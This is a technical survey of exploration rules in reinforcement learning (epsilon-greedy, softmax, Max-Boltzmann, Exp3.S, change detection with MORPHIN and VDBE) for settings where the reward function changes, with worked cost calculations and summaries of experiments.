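With a goal reward of 1, the softmax agent moves almost at random at a distance of 20, where purely random moves would take it towards the goal 50% of the time. With a reward of 100 and the same temperature, it takes a particular wrong step at that distance about once in 280 billion moves. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 moves towards the goal 95% of the time in every row of the table.

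No single temperature gives softmax the same rate of exploration across the grid. It explores least beside the goal, where the gaps between action values are largest, and most when the agent is far away. This can help when the goal moves, because the agent wanders more in areas far from the old goal. But if the temperature is high enough for useful exploration near the goal, the agent may struggle to get there.

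### Max-Boltzmann exploration

Max-Boltzmann exploration, which Marco Wiering proposed in 1999, works like epsilon-greedy, except that the agent draws its exploratory actions from the softmax probabilities instead of uniformly. This addresses a common objection to epsilon-greedy, that it explores the worst action as often as the second best. It also limits exploratory draws to a share ε of the steps, so the combined share of poor actions can't exceed ε, however many there are.

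With the combination, though, the agent takes even longer than under softmax alone to discover that an avoided action has improved. It can try B only on the steps when it explores, and even then only with the softmax probability. With ε = 0.1, every wait in the two-action example is ten times as long as under softmax alone, about 256,000 steps at T = 0.1 and 520 at T = 0.34. At a very high temperature, the softmax draw becomes uniform and the wait falls to 140 steps, the same as for epsilon-greedy.

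Max-Boltzmann is easy to confuse with the exploration floor because both use an ε and a temperature. With a floor, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and samples from the softmax otherwise, so every action keeps a minimum probability. With Max-Boltzmann, the agent samples from the softmax with probability ε and takes the greedy action otherwise, which guarantees no useful minimum. At T = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the floor needs 96 steps, compared with 256,000 for Max-Boltzmann.

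### When the softmax average enters the learning update

So far, softmax has only selected actions. In Sarsa it also affects the learning target, which on average contains the next state's action values weighted by the softmax probabilities. Researchers call this weighted average the Boltzmann operator:

boltz(Q) = Σ_a Q(s, a) exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The softmax-weighted average of the value estimates can fall when one estimate rises, because the change also shifts the weights. Suppose action A has an estimate of 1 and action B has an estimate of 0, with temperature T = 0.34. If B's estimate rises to 0.2, the average falls from 0.95 to 0.93, because the agent takes B more often and B's estimate is still lower than A's.

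If A then rises by 0.1 to 1.1 and B falls by 0.1 to 0.1, the average rises by 0.12, from 0.93 to 1.05, even though neither estimate moved by more than 0.1. A maximum can never change by more than the largest change in the estimates, and neither can the fixed mixture of maximum and mean that epsilon-greedy produces. Operators with this property are called non-expansions. The standard convergence argument relies on the property because it ensures that discounting shrinks errors at every update. With a discount factor of 0.98, discounting doesn't offset the growth in this example.

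Asadi and Littman constructed a task with a single decision between two actions. With softmax at a temperature of about 0.06, the update has two sets of values at which it can settle, and Sarsa's estimates kept moving back and forth between them. The problem seems to be uncommon. When they applied softmax to 200 randomly generated tasks, the calculation failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one set of values at which the update could settle.

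They proposed a replacement called mellowmax:

mm(Q) = (1/ω) ln[ (1/K) Σ_a exp(ω Q(s, a)) ]

Here K is the number of actions and ω (omega) is a positive constant. The result approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain average as ω nears zero. With ω = 1/T, mellowmax equals the soft Q-learning value minus T ln K, so it leaves out the bonus for merely having several actions. Mellowmax is a non-expansion, and it had a single resting point in all 200 random tasks. The agent still chooses actions with softmax, but it calculates a separate temperature for each state so that the average value of its choices equals the mellowmax value.

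Q-learning with softmax exploration doesn't have this problem, because its target uses the maximum action value in the next state. For Sarsa, a reward change could make the problem more serious, because if the new task has two fixed points, the values learned under the old reward may influence which one the agent reaches.

### Comparisons under a fixed reward

The available experiments comparing epsilon-greedy and softmax are mostly small and several years old, and nearly all keep the reward function fixed. They also tend to test only one setting of each rule, without matching how much the agents explore.

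Groot Kormelink, Drugan and Wiering (2018), in *Exploration Methods for Connectionist Q-learning in Bomberman*, trained agents on a game in which four players on a 7 × 7 grid try to blow each other up. An agent earned 100 points for killing an opponent and 30 for breaking a wall, and lost 300 for dying. Each agent used Q-learning with a small neural network and played a million training games against opponents with fixed behavior. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each rule and measured performance in test games without exploration:

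| Rule | Settings | Win rate | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Boltzmann | ε = 0.3, temperature falling from 200 to 1 | 88% | 96 |
| Epsilon-greedy, decreasing | ε falling from 0.3 to 0.05 | 86% | 66 |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant | ε = 0.3 | 79% | 3 |
| Greedy | none | 58% | −346 |
| Random | none | 8% | −336 |

Max-Boltzmann scored more points than decreasing epsilon-greedy by more than the margin of error, but its lead in win rate was within that margin. It pulled ahead only in the last tenth of training, when its temperature was low. With values on the scale of these rewards, a softmax draw at a temperature near 1 usually picks the action with the highest estimated value. The agent was therefore exploring far less than 30% of the time, even though its ε was 0.3, so the late improvement may have come from exploring less rather than from choosing better actions to explore. The experiment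 also had no agent that used softmax alone.

Zangirolami and Borrotti (2023), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, compared seven rules in a driving simulator. The agent chose among five steering angles and earned more reward the closer it stayed to the center of the road. They trained one model for each rule with a replay buffer of 1,000 episodes and another with a buffer of 2,000. They then ran 300 test episodes per model from ten new starting points and counted how many ended without a collision:

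| Rule | Buffer of 1,000 episodes | Buffer of 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 60% | 36% |
| Epsilon-greedy, decreasing ε | 49% | 44% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε set by a Bayesian method | 87% | 72% |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 82% | 76% |
| Max-Boltzmann, ε = 0.05, T = 0.1 | 84% | 69% |

The first and last rows give the most informative comparison because both agents used the same ε and differed only in how they drew exploratory actions. Max-Boltzmann did much better with either buffer. Yet the Bayesian method, which still explored uniformly but lowered ε almost to zero early in training, did about as well as softmax. The constant epsilon-greedy agent may therefore have done worse simply because it made too many random steering movements. Each cell also comes from only one trained model, so chance could explain some of the differences.

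Asadi and Littman found a clearer advantage for softmax in a maze where a taxi received a reward of 1 for delivering one passenger, 3 for two and 15 for three. They tried several settings of each rule, tuned the step size for each setting and averaged 25 runs of 300,000 steps. Sarsa with epsilon-greedy rarely delivered all three passengers, while Sarsa with softmax or the mellowmax policy received significantly more reward. The maze has many good but suboptimal routes, and the agent has to keep exploring without constantly interrupting a long sequence of useful moves.

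Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, compared two agents on two difficult Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. The agents differed only in whether they drew exploratory actions uniformly or by softmax. The softmax agent scored higher early in training, but both ended with about the same average score. Both agents received a bonus for novelty, and the softmax used values learned from that bonus rather than from the game's rewards, so the result has limited bearing on agents that rely on reward estimates alone.

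### A comparison with corrupted rewards

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) compared epsilon-greedy and softmax while altering the reward. They trained Sarsa agents on fifty 20 × 20 grids with obstacles. Each grid's only rewards came from reaching goals, which were worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and lay between 20 and 25 steps from the start. The step size was 0.125 and the discount factor 0.95. From episode 1,000, when the agents had learned a route, an adversary reversed the sign of the goal reward with probability p each time the agent reached a goal.

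With p = 0.3, performance fell sharply under both rules. Epsilon-greedy agents with a low but nonzero ε later regained some of the lost performance, but softmax agents did not. With p above 0.4, every learned policy failed. The adversary needed the fewest corrupted rewards to cause this failure when it attacked in every episode. Majadas and colleagues concluded that epsilon-greedy is more robust than softmax, partly because a suitable temperature is hard to find.

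The settings they compared were far from equivalent. They varied ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used the same values for the temperature, except that they replaced 0 with a value close to zero. By the grid formula above, the gap at 20 steps from a goal worth 1 is only about 0.037 in this task. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax therefore steps towards the goal only about 1.4 times as often as away from it, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and four actions takes the action it rates highest 92.5% of the time. Every temperature except the one near zero made softmax close to random at the start of each episode.

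The experiment also tested whether the agent could withstand a run of reversed rewards, which is different from recovery. With p = 0.3, a goal worth 1 still yields 0.4 on average, more than the agent can get anywhere except at another goal, so it should keep going there. But if its estimate for the final step is 0.4, three reversed rewards in a row push that estimate below zero. The agent then rates the goal below wandering without reward, and it needs exploration to return and correct the estimate. This fits the finding that consecutive attacks did the most damage, and it could explain why a purely greedy agent failed while agents with a little exploration partly recovered.

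When the adversary reverses every reward, the goals yield a negative reward, so avoiding them is the correct response to what the agent observes. Majadas and colleagues count that as a failure because their agent is supposed to keep pursuing the original reward. A designer who has changed the reward on purpose wants the agent to adapt, but an agent that kept following its old estimates would look robust by Majadas and colleagues' measure.

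## Deciding how much exploration to keep

An agent loses some reward to random actions for as long as it keeps exploring. If it explores too little, though, it loses more after each reward change, because it takes longer to discover that a neglected action has improved. The right amount of exploration depends mainly on how often the reward changes and how much reward a random action loses.

### Balancing the two losses

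Suppose the reward changes every L steps, and each change makes a neglected action the best one. For an epsilon-greedy agent with K actions, the loss in each period of L steps is roughly:

loss = εcL + DnK/ε

The first term is the reward lost to exploring. The agent takes a random action on a share ε of its steps and loses an average of c each time. The second term is the reward lost while recovering from a change. The agent tries the neglected action once every K/ε steps on average and needs n tries before that action's estimated value exceeds that of the action it previously favored. Until then, the agent loses D on each step.

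A larger ε raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, cL − DnK/ε², is zero:

best ε = √(DnK/(cL))

At that setting the two terms are equal, and the loss per period is 2√(cDnKL).

In the two-action example from the previous section, the reward for B rose from 0 to 2 while A stayed at 1. The agent needed seven tries of B and lost 1 unit on each step until it switched, so K = 2, n = 7 and D = 1. A random draw picks the worse action half the time, so c = 0.5. If a change like this comes every 10,000 steps, the best ε is √(14/5,000), or about 0.053:

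| ε | Exploring, L = 10,000 | Recovering | Total, L = 10,000 | Total, L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 140 | 640 | 50,140 |
| 0.053 | 265 | 265 | 530 | 26,700 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1,400 | 1,450 | 6,400 |
| 0.0053 | 26 | 2,650 | 2,670 | 5,290 |

When the reward function changes every 10,000 steps, the agent loses less than half as much reward at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.01. When it changes every million steps, the agent loses almost eight times as much at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.01. The losses are equal when it changes every 28,000 steps. An ε that worked well on one task is therefore a poor guide to another where the reward function changes much more or less often.

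Designers rarely know L, but a rough estimate is enough, because doubling or halving the best ε raises the loss by only 25%. If L could be anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000, a designer can set ε for L = 100,000, which gives about 0.017. The agent then loses at most 74% more than it would with the best ε for the true L.

### Where the formula is only approximate

The formula double-counts slightly because it includes both exploration during the recovery and the steps on which the agent tries B. A more careful count for ε = 0.1 and L = 10,000 gives 626 instead of 640.

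The formula fails if the agent can't recover before the next change. At ε = 0.001 and L = 10,000, seven tries would take 14,000 steps on average. It then gives a loss of about 14,000, although an agent that never tried B would lose only 10,000.

The formula also assumes that every change requires exploration. When the preferred action gets worse and the other estimates are right, a greedy agent switches without exploring. If only one change in four makes a neglected action the best, the reward lost during recovery, averaged over all changes, falls to a quarter and the best ε halves to about 0.026.

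The number of tries depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the agent needs to try B four times, so the best ε is 0.04 and the loss per period is 400. But if the rewards are noisy, a larger step size makes the estimates noisier, and the agent may switch back and forth between good and bad actions.

In a task with many states, L should count visits to the state where the agent has to change its choice. A delivery robot that passes a junction once every 50 steps visits it 200 times in 10,000 steps, so L is 200. With the other numbers unchanged, the best ε there is 0.37. If each try requires two exploratory moves in a row, the reward lost during recovery grows with 1/ε², and the best ε is inversely proportional to the cube root of L instead of the square root.

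### Why exploration should fade only under a fixed reward

If the reward function never changes, exploration should decline toward zero. Each time the agent retries an inferior action, it loses as much reward as before but learns less. Suppose two actions differ by 0.5 in average reward. With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent takes the worse one 5% of the time and loses about 25,000 units of reward over a million steps.

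An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each action's estimate, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers evidence about that action. The agent therefore takes the worse action less and less often. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives a bound on the average loss of such rules that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an exploration constant of 3, the bound in this example is about 170.

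For tasks with states, Singh and colleagues give an epsilon-greedy schedule that sets ε to c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent becomes greedy in the long run but still tries every action infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. That sum increases slowly, though, so with c = 0.5 the agent makes only about seven random draws in its first million visits to a state.

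This schedule explores too little after a reward change. Suppose B becomes the better of two actions after 10,000 visits. By visit 160,000, the agent has only a 50% chance of having tried B since the change. It needs about 10¹⁶ visits to average seven tries.

This problem extends beyond epsilon-greedy. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that if a rule's loss grows only logarithmically under fixed rewards, its loss under changing rewards can't be of smaller order than N/ln N over N steps. To keep its loss that low under fixed rewards, the agent can try an inferior action only about ln N times. Over a million steps, that is around 14 tries, on average about 70,000 steps apart. If the action becomes the best one between tries, the agent has no evidence of the change until it next tries that action.

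When the reward changes, no rule can guarantee a loss of smaller order than √N over N steps. Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million steps is about 14 with a fixed reward, 1,000 for the best possible rule with changing rewards, and 72,000 for a rule designed for fixed rewards but used with changing ones.

### Cooling a softmax agent

In softmax, exploration fades as the temperature T falls. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* contains two theorems about how fast to lower T under a fixed reward. They are easier to state in terms of the inverse temperature, 1/T, which rises as the agent becomes greedier.

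The first theorem gives a minimum rate of increase for 1/T. Even an agent that knows the exact average rewards of two actions takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap/T)). This probability has to fall roughly as 1/t, where t is the current step, for the total loss to grow only logarithmically. That requires 1/T to grow at least as fast as ln(t × gap²)/gap, which is ln(t)/gap apart from a constant. With a gap of 0.1, the formula gives 1/T = 92 at step one million, or a temperature of 0.011.

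The second theorem limits how fast 1/T can rise early on. If 1/T exceeds 2 ln t at every step from the start, there is a two-action problem on which the agent's expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. In that problem, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives either 1 or 0 and is better on average, but its first few tries may all give 0. The agent then estimates that A is better by 0.5 and tries B with a probability of about exp(−0.5/T).

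With an inverse temperature of 4 ln t, for example, the probability of trying B at step t is about 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. If the agent still has the wrong estimate at step 10, it has only about a 10% chance of ever trying B again.

For any gap below 0.5, ln(t)/gap grows faster than 2 ln t. A schedule that cools fast enough to stop wasting steps on slightly worse actions is therefore dangerous if the agent follows it from the beginning. The paper works around this by keeping T at 1 for an initial phase and then lowering it sharply. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, the initial phase lasts about 120,000 steps. On this evidence, the paper concludes that ordinary softmax limits regret no better than epsilon-greedy.

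Neither theorem covers a changing reward, but the low temperature that suits a fixed reward would be a serious handicap if the reward changed. At T = 0.011, the agent tries an action with an estimated gap of 0.1 about once in 10,000 steps, and one with a gap of 0.5 about once in 10²⁰. The paper's more practical remedy gives each action its own amount of randomness, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. This wouldn't solve the problem either, because tries from before the change would still reduce the randomness.

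*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) repairs softmax by interrupting it with short periods in which the agent tries every action equally often. The softmax part of phase i lasts K × 2^i steps, so the interruptions become steadily rarer. This works well for a fixed reward. With two actions, however, the softmax part under way at step one million lasts about 524,000 steps, and a change in the reward just after it begins could go unnoticed for that long. Keeping every phase the same length would avoid this, but the forced exploration would then never taper off.

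Softmax with a well-chosen constant temperature can beat epsilon-greedy. In the two-action example with a change every 10,000 steps, softmax at T = 0.23 loses about 280 per period, roughly half as much as the best epsilon-greedy setting. But that temperature suits only a gap of about 1 between the actions' estimated values, while the epsilon-greedy setting works equally well for any gap.

### How Exp3.S follows a change of the best action

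Exp3.S combines softmax with permanent exploration and has a guarantee for changing rewards. It applies to bandit problems with K actions. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for rewards that may change in any way at all, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. Each action i has a weight wᵢ that starts at 1, and every step works as follows:

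1. The agent gives action i the probability pᵢ = (1 − ε) × wᵢ/Σw + ε/K, where Σw is the sum of all weights.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and receives a reward x.
3. It divides the reward by the probability of that action, which gives x/pᵢ, and multiplies the action's weight by exp(εx/(Kpᵢ)).
4. It adds eσ/K times the old sum of weights to every action's weight, where e is about 2.718 and σ is a small constant.

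The ε/K term in step 1 is the exploration floor, the minimum probability of choosing each action. Auer and colleagues include it because the agent might otherwise miss an action that gives little reward at first but would give a large reward later.

The division in step 3 compensates for some actions being tried less often. If an action is chosen with probability 5% and gives a reward of 1, it is credited with 20 about once every 20 steps, so its average credit per step equals its true reward. Without step 4, the weights would be softmax weights for each action's total estimated reward, with a temperature of K/ε.

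Softmax on total rewards adapts slowly to a change because old rewards still count in full. Suppose ε is 0.1, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0 for 10,000 steps, and then the rewards swap. At the swap, A's weight is about exp(500) times B's. B then catches up at the same rate that A pulled ahead, so their weights take about 10,000 more steps to become equal.

Step 4 prevents this by giving every action a fraction of the total weight on every step. With σ = 1/20,000, B's weight never stays far below 0.14% of A's, however long A has been better. After the swap, each early try of B multiplies its weight by about e, so B's weight catches up with A's after about seven tries, or about 130 steps. The floor ensures that B is still tried, but without the shared weight B would need more tries to catch up.

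### The guarantee for Exp3.S

Auer and colleagues compare Exp3.S with an ideal player who knows all the rewards in advance and takes one action throughout each of S stretches of time. Over N steps, the average loss relative to that player is at most:

K(S ln(K/σ) + eσN)/ε + (e − 1)εN

This has the same shape as the cost formula, with one term that falls as ε rises and one that grows with it. If the designer sets σ to 1/N and knows S, the best ε makes the bound 2√(e − 1) × √(KN(S ln(KN) + e)). For S stretches of equal length L, leaving out a small term, the two results compare as follows:

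| | Exploration rate | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| Cost formula | √(DnK/(cL)) | 2√(cDnKL) |
| Exp3.S | √(K ln(KN)/(1.7L)) | at most 2.6√(KL ln(KN)) |

Both exploration rates fall with the square root of L, and both losses rise with it. The logarithm in the Exp3.S row has the same role as n, because it reflects how many tries an action needs to recover from its minimum weight.

With two actions, a million steps and a reward change every 10,000 steps, the recommended ε for Exp3.S is 0.041, close to the 0.053 from the loss formula. The upper bound on the loss for Exp3.S is about 1,400 per period for rewards of up to 1. Rewards in the two-action example go up to 2, which doubles the bound to 2,800, over five times the 530 from the loss formula. Exp3.S may do better than this in practice, since the bound has to hold for the worst possible sequence of rewards.

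The designer also has to know roughly how many changes to expect. When S, the number of stretches, is unknown, Auer and colleagues set ε as if there were only one stretch, and the bound grows with S instead of √S. For 100 stretches in a million steps, the bound rises from about 141,000 to about 541,000. Not knowing N, the number of steps, is less serious because the agent can restart the algorithm in rounds that double in length, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4.

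The same square root appears when the agent discards old evidence. Garivier and Moulines analyzed a version of UCB that discounts past observations, so the exploration bonus for a neglected action grows again. In their bound on the number of wrong choices, one term rises and another falls as the agent discards a larger share of its evidence per step. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) lists several later methods whose bounds also grow with about √N, or with the square root of the product of N and the number of changes.

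Slow drift needs a different rule, because the best action may change hundreds of times while the differences between actions remain tiny. The number of switches is then a poor measure of how much reward a wrong choice loses. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, instead measure drift by adding up the largest change in any action's average reward at each step. For K actions and a total drift of V over N steps, they set ε in proportion to (KV/N)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, when the comparison player may switch actions as often as it likes. With two actions and a total drift of 10 over a million steps, their formula gives ε = 0.073.

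None of these bounds covers an agent that has to travel through many states to reach the improved reward. For such an agent, the bounds are more useful for deciding how ε should scale with L than for predicting the loss.

### How permanent exploration changes the learned values

An agent that explores permanently never follows its greedy policy exactly. Sarsa's values include the cost of future random actions, while Q-learning's do not.

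Cliff walking is the standard illustration. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns (Weatherwax, 2007, *LEARN_CW_Script*). The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and a cliff runs along the bottom row between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start (O'Reilly, *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*). Rewards are not discounted.

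The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares beside the cliff, or about 22% per trip. Counting only the penalty for that fall, the agent averages around −35, although Q-learning values the route at −13.

A route one row further from the edge takes 15 moves, but the agent falls only if it makes two wrong moves in a row, which happens on fewer than 1% of trips. Sarsa's values reflect the difference. Zhong found in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* that Sarsa tends to keep away from the cliff, which reduces the risk but takes more steps.

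Which values are more useful depends on what happens to exploration later. Q-learning's are more useful if the designer plans to switch exploration off after training, because they already give the route that will be best then, while Sarsa's route collects more reward if exploration is permanent. But Sarsa's correct values depend on ε, so the agent has to relearn them whenever ε changes, even if the reward function stays the same. This includes cases where a designer raises exploration only after detecting a change in the reward function.

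Because Sarsa avoids places where random actions used to be penalized, it also gathers less evidence about whether they still are. Suppose the cliff becomes safe ground, opening a much shorter route. An agent that walks along the edge steps onto the former cliff about once every four or five trips, while an agent one row further away does so only about once every 160 trips.

### When random actions are dangerous

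The average reward lost per random action, c, includes losses from rare accidents, which can dominate it. Suppose half of all random draws in the two-action example cause an accident that reduces reward by 100, so c rises from 0.5 to 50. With a change every 10,000 steps, the best ε falls from 0.053 to 0.0053, and the loss per period rises from about 530 to about 5,290. Making the periods 100 times longer instead would lower the best ε by the same amount, because it depends on c and the period length L only through their product.

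A single ε is therefore a poor choice when some states are much more dangerous than others. Beside the cliff, one random move in four incurs a penalty of 100, so c is at least 25. In the open part of the grid, a random move wastes about one step on average. All else equal, the best ε beside the cliff would be about one-fifth of the best ε elsewhere.

Softmax reduces the risk without separate settings, because it rarely tries an action with a very low estimated value. At T = 0.1, it almost never chooses an action whose estimated value is 10 below the best. This protects the agent only after it has learned that the action is dangerous, and an exploration floor removes the protection.

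Averages are the wrong basis for choosing ε if an accident is irreversible. Suppose one of four actions would destroy the delivery robot and ε is only 0.001. Over 1,000 visits to the state where that action is available, the robot has a 22% chance of taking it at least once. If the robot keeps running, a smaller nonzero ε only delays the accident.

It is safer to remove such actions from the random draw or to explore in a simulator. But if a reward change later makes a removed action safe and valuable, the agent cannot learn this, and the designer has to check by other means and decide whether to allow it again.

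## Detecting a change and exploring again

Permanent exploration loses reward even during long stretches when nothing changes. The alternative is to explore very little and explore more only when the reward function changes. This saves a lot of reward if the designer knows when the change happens. But if the agent has to detect the change from its own rewards, it can miss the changes that require exploration.

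### Resetting exploration after a known change

Designers often know when the reward function changes because they changed it themselves, for example by editing a penalty or refitting a reward model. They can increase exploration at that moment and then gradually reduce it again.

In the two-action example, the agent must try the improved action B seven times before it switches. If it acts at random for 30 steps after the change and greedily at all other times, it gets its seven tries in 99.9% of runs and loses about 15 units of reward. The best constant ε loses about 530 units if the reward changes every 10,000 steps. An unnecessary reset would also lose about 15 units, so designers can reset exploration after every edit in a task this small without losing much reward.

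Tasks with many states need a longer burst of exploration. If ε starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% after each episode, it reaches 0.01 after 458 episodes. If the episodes are equally long, the agent takes as many random actions in that time as it would in 99 fully random episodes.

Concentrating exploration in some episodes also helps the agent reach distant states. With four possible moves at each step, an agent that moves at random completes a detour of five particular moves about once in 1,000 attempts. With ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers a different move at every step completes it about once in 100 million attempts. Making one episode in ten fully random uses about as many random actions as a constant ε of 0.1, but the agent completes the detour about 10,000 times as often.

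A softmax agent can reset its temperature instead. If an action has a gap of 1, raising T from 0.1 to 1 makes the agent try it about once every 4 steps rather than once every 22,000. But resetting to the initial temperature isn't always enough, because the gaps are often small at the start of training and much larger by the time the reward changes.

### The Page-Hinkley test

If nobody knows when the reward changes, the agent needs a monitor. The Page-Hinkley test is a simple one that adds up small deviations from the average until they are too large to ignore. De la Rosa and colleagues apply it to the total reward per episode, or return. To detect a fall, the test works as follows after each episode:

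1. It updates the mean of all returns so far.
2. It subtracts the new return and a small tolerance from that mean, and adds the result to a running sum.
3. If the sum is negative, it sets the sum to zero.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

De la Rosa and colleagues give a threshold of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5 as example settings. If the return falls by 150, each episode adds 149.5 to the sum, which passes 300 in the third episode. If the return falls by 5, each episode adds only 4.5, and the sum passes 300 in the 67th episode.

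These figures treat the mean as fixed, but the mean also falls as poor returns come in. If the agent has 300 episodes of history when the change happens, the delays are longer:

| Fall in return | Alarm with a fixed mean | Alarm with a moving mean |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3rd episode | 3rd episode |
| 5 | 67th episode | 76th episode |
| 1 | 601st episode | never |

With a fall of 1, the mean catches up with the new returns before the sum comes close to the threshold. The sum peaks at about 58 and then shrinks.

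The threshold also has to suit the noise in the returns. These settings produce a false alarm about once in 3,200 episodes when the returns have a standard deviation of 10, but about once in 300 when it is 20. At the higher rate, if each alarm started the 458-episode schedule above, ε would rarely reach its minimum.

Some real changes also trigger an alarm but don't require more exploration. If a developer refits a reward model and all its scores drop by the same amount, returns fall even though the best policy may be the same.

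### MORPHIN

De la Rosa and colleagues propose MORPHIN, which connects the Page-Hinkley test to a Q-learning agent with epsilon-greedy exploration. When the test raises an alarm, ε resets to 1 and then decays exponentially towards its minimum. The agent keeps its whole table of action values.

MORPHIN also raises the step size when the agent's predictions are wrong:

step size = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + exp(k − |error|))

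Here α is the normal step size, α_max is the largest allowed, and k is the error at which the step size is halfway between α and α_max. De la Rosa and colleagues give k = 5 as an example. With α = 0.1 and α_max = 0.5, the step size is 0.103 for an error of 0, 0.3 for an error of 5 and 0.497 for an error of 10.

The step size adjusts to each error separately, without needing an alarm. This helps the agent overwrite outdated values quickly, but a single unusual reward can also make it overwrite accurate ones. The constant k is in units of reward, so a designer has to choose it for each task. In a task where errors never exceed 1, k = 5 would leave the step size almost unchanged.

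The main test was the 9 × 9 grid from earlier, where the goal moves between opposite corners every 300 episodes. An agent that goes straight to the goal gets a return of 93. If it instead spends 57 steps without finding the goal, it gets −57, a fall of 150, so the detector should react within a few episodes. De la Rosa and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 runs:

| | MORPHIN | Q-learning with decaying ε |
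|---|---|---|
| Episodes to converge after the first swap | 136 | 256 |
| After the second swap | 175 | not within 300 |
| After the third swap | 168 | not within 300 |
| Total steps in 1,500 episodes | 23,292 | 40,684 |

The shortest route takes eight moves. MORPHIN averaged 15.5 steps per episode over the whole run and the other agent 27.1.

MORPHIN took longer to recover after the second swap than after the first, even though the second swap returned the goal to its first corner, where values kept from earlier training might have helped. De la Rosa and colleagues count it as a success that the table still held high values around both goals at the end. But the high values around the absent goal are outdated and may draw the agent the wrong way. The exploration schedule probably also slows recovery, since the agent can't settle on a route while ε is still high.

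The comparison agent never raised its ε again, so the experiment shows only that exploring again is better than not doing so. It included no agent with a constant ε and none with softmax, so a designer can't use it to judge whether detection is worth adding.

In the traffic-signal test, MORPHIN recovered quickly after traffic increased, while the ordinary Q-learning agent did poorly for a long time. However, the alarm also gave MORPHIN new signal phases designed for heavy traffic, so renewed exploration may not fully explain its recovery. The detector missed the later decrease in traffic.

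### Letting prediction errors set epsilon

Value-difference based exploration, which Michel Tokic proposed in 2010, has no alarm. It gives each state its own ε, which rises when the agent's estimates change a lot and falls when they settle. After each step in state s:

f = 1 − exp(−α|error|/φ)

ε(s) ← w f + (1 − w) ε(s)

The product α|error| is the size of the change in the estimate. The constant φ sets how large a change must be to matter, and w is the weight of the latest step.

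Suppose A's reward falls from 1 to 0 and the agent has a step size of 0.1, with φ = 0.1, w = 0.25 and ε near zero. If it keeps taking A, its first error is −1, so f is 0.63 and ε rises to 0.16. Over the next five tries, ε rises to 0.42, and it then declines as the errors shrink.

Noisy rewards can keep ε high even when the reward function is constant. If every reward is randomly 1 above or below its average, the errors never shrink and ε stays at about 0.6. A larger φ prevents this but also weakens the response to a real change.

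Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, note that Tokic presented the method for bandits with fixed rewards. In their own method, ε represents how much the agent should distrust its current value estimates. The agent predicts its return in two ways, one using the next action with the highest estimated value and the other using the average over all next actions, and raises ε when the average fits better. Because ε depends on evidence from the whole run, it might respond only slowly to a late change in the reward.

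Tokic and Palm (2012), in *Gradient Algorithms for Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs*, tested VDBE-Softmax on a changing task. VDBE-Softmax is Max-Boltzmann exploration with the value-difference rule setting ε in each state. The temperature is 1, and the agent first rescales the values in each state to lie between −1 and 1. The rescaling fixes one weakness of Max-Boltzmann by ensuring that exploratory draws never exclude an action completely. With two actions, the worse one gets at least 12% of these draws.

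The task is a cliff walk with three phases. The cliff has one square for the first 200 episodes and ten squares for the next 800. In the last 2,000 episodes, it has 20 squares, and a second goal worth 500 appears. The reward at the first goal only cancels the penalties along the shortest route there, so the best return without the second goal is 0.

A purely greedy agent always ended with a return of 0. It found its way around each longer cliff, because falling off lowered the values of its old route, but it didn't switch to the new goal.

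Tokic and Palm also had the agents learn their exploration settings, such as ε, the temperature or φ. In the global version, an agent draws a setting at random for each episode and shifts towards settings that produced above-average returns. In the local version, it adjusts a separate setting for each state, based on the estimated value of the action it took. All the adaptive agents did better than the greedy agent by the end. VDBE-Softmax with global adaptation received the most reward, while the local versions became greedy too quickly and found the second goal less often. If a global agent happens to draw a high setting and reaches the second goal, the large return makes it explore more.

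Vieira (2026), in *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity*, also ties exploration to a mismatch signal, which the agent gets by comparing where it tends to go with what the environment currently supports. Exploration peaks at an intermediate mismatch and is at most 9% of that peak when the mismatch is five times that level. The agent may therefore explore less after a very large change than after a moderate one.

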